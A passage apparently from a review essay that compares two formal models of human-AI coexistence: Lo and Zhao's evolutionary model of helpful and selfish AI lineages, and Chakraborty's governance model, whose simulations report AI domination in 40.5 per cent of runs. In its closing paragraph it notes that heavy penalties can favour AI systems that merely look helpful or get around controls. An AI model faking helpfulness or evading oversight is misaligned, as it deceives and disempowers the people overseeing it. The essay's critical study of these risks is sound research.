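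The model's treatment of human behaviour is its least convincing part. In the model, careful targeting spreads or disappears because one of two inherited types of people multiplies faster than the other, over generations of 25 to 30 years. Real people can change their minds within a week of reading about a dangerous product. They can also set up a public inspectorate and pay for it through taxes, which makes free riders contribute. In the companion paper by Lo and Zhao, AI lineages that learn don't have to wait for a rare type to spread. The same should apply to people, who pass on what they learn through schools, laws and institutions.

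Learning doesn't always help, because people can also learn within a few months that checking AI systems is tedious and that nothing bad happens when they stop. The free-rider problem exists among voters and companies even though they don't inherit their policies. The biological version is mainly wrong about the speed and in its assumption that nobody can organise a remedy.

Most of the results also assume that selection works instantly on AI lineages, so that they always show the favoured share of helpful behaviour. Suppose that most instances belong to a lineage that helps half of the time, and that for every thousand of them there is one instance from a lineage that helps a fifth of the time. In the running example, the rarer lineage grows faster, but only by about 1.2 per cent per generation. It would take at least 570 AI generations on average to catch up, or more than 140 years if each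 lasted three months. That would give people a long time to act. But developers could make the same change in one generation by retraining their models, so the slowness of selection would not protect people from companies that decided helpfulness was too expensive.

Finally, the argument depends on a kind of shock that may not occur in the real world. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that would permanently eliminate AI instances unless somebody restored them. Companies today keep copies of their weights and restart their own systems after a fault, because those systems make money. A technician restoring a failed data centre doesn't select models by how much they have helped humanity. If rescue worked like that, targeting accuracy would be close to one half, and dependence would favour AI systems that give no help at all.

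### Mutual benefit without rival lineages

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models the same mutual need with more hopeful results. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" instead of the simple obedience expected of robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. People supply AI with energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, while AI supplies people with memory, prediction and physical work. Whether this exchange stays beneficial depends on rules that limit conflict and keep decisions reversible.

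In the mathematical version, every person and AI agent has a physical, a psychological and a social condition, and AI agents also have some freedom to develop. Society always moves in the direction that raises a single score, which adds safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI development and subtracts conflict. Chakraborty proves that society settles into one stable state if self-regulation, governance and the penalties for conflict are strong enough compared with the pull of mutual benefit.

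The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Chakraborty uses "coexistence equilibrium" for any state in which no small change can improve the score. Without further assumptions, people could fare badly in such a state. Using a single score also removes the central difficulty in Lo and Zhao's paper. If everyone's behaviour always moves society towards a higher total, nobody can gain by leaving the helping to others.

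Chakraborty's simulations are more informative because they allow for bad outcomes. They track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence and 40.5 per cent to domination by AI. In the other 7 per cent, the two sides remained stuck in a relationship of little benefit. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination by AI. The coexistence figure is close to Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent only by coincidence, since their runs differed in the timing of shocks rather than in starting levels.

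Both models suggest that an early lead for AI is dangerous and that mutual benefit can break down, but they differ on what sustains that benefit. In Chakraborty's simulations, coexistence improves, up to a point, as each side gains more from the other. However, the simulations treat AI as a single quantity, so they can't show a helpful system losing ground to a selfish competitor. Lo and Zhao's model can show this, and in it a lineage that provides a large benefit to both populations can still lose to a selfish one.

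Chakraborty also compared different strengths of governance. On an index of coexistence that runs up to about 1, the standard setting scored 0.99, no governance scored 0.32 and excessive governance scored 0.35. Excessive governance scored low partly because the index counts a high level of AI development as part of coexistence, so a society that deliberately kept its AI systems weak would score badly even if its people were content. Lo and Zhao give a better reason for caution about heavy-handed control. When people can't judge AI behaviour perfectly, very strong penalties favour systems that merely look helpful or get around the controls.
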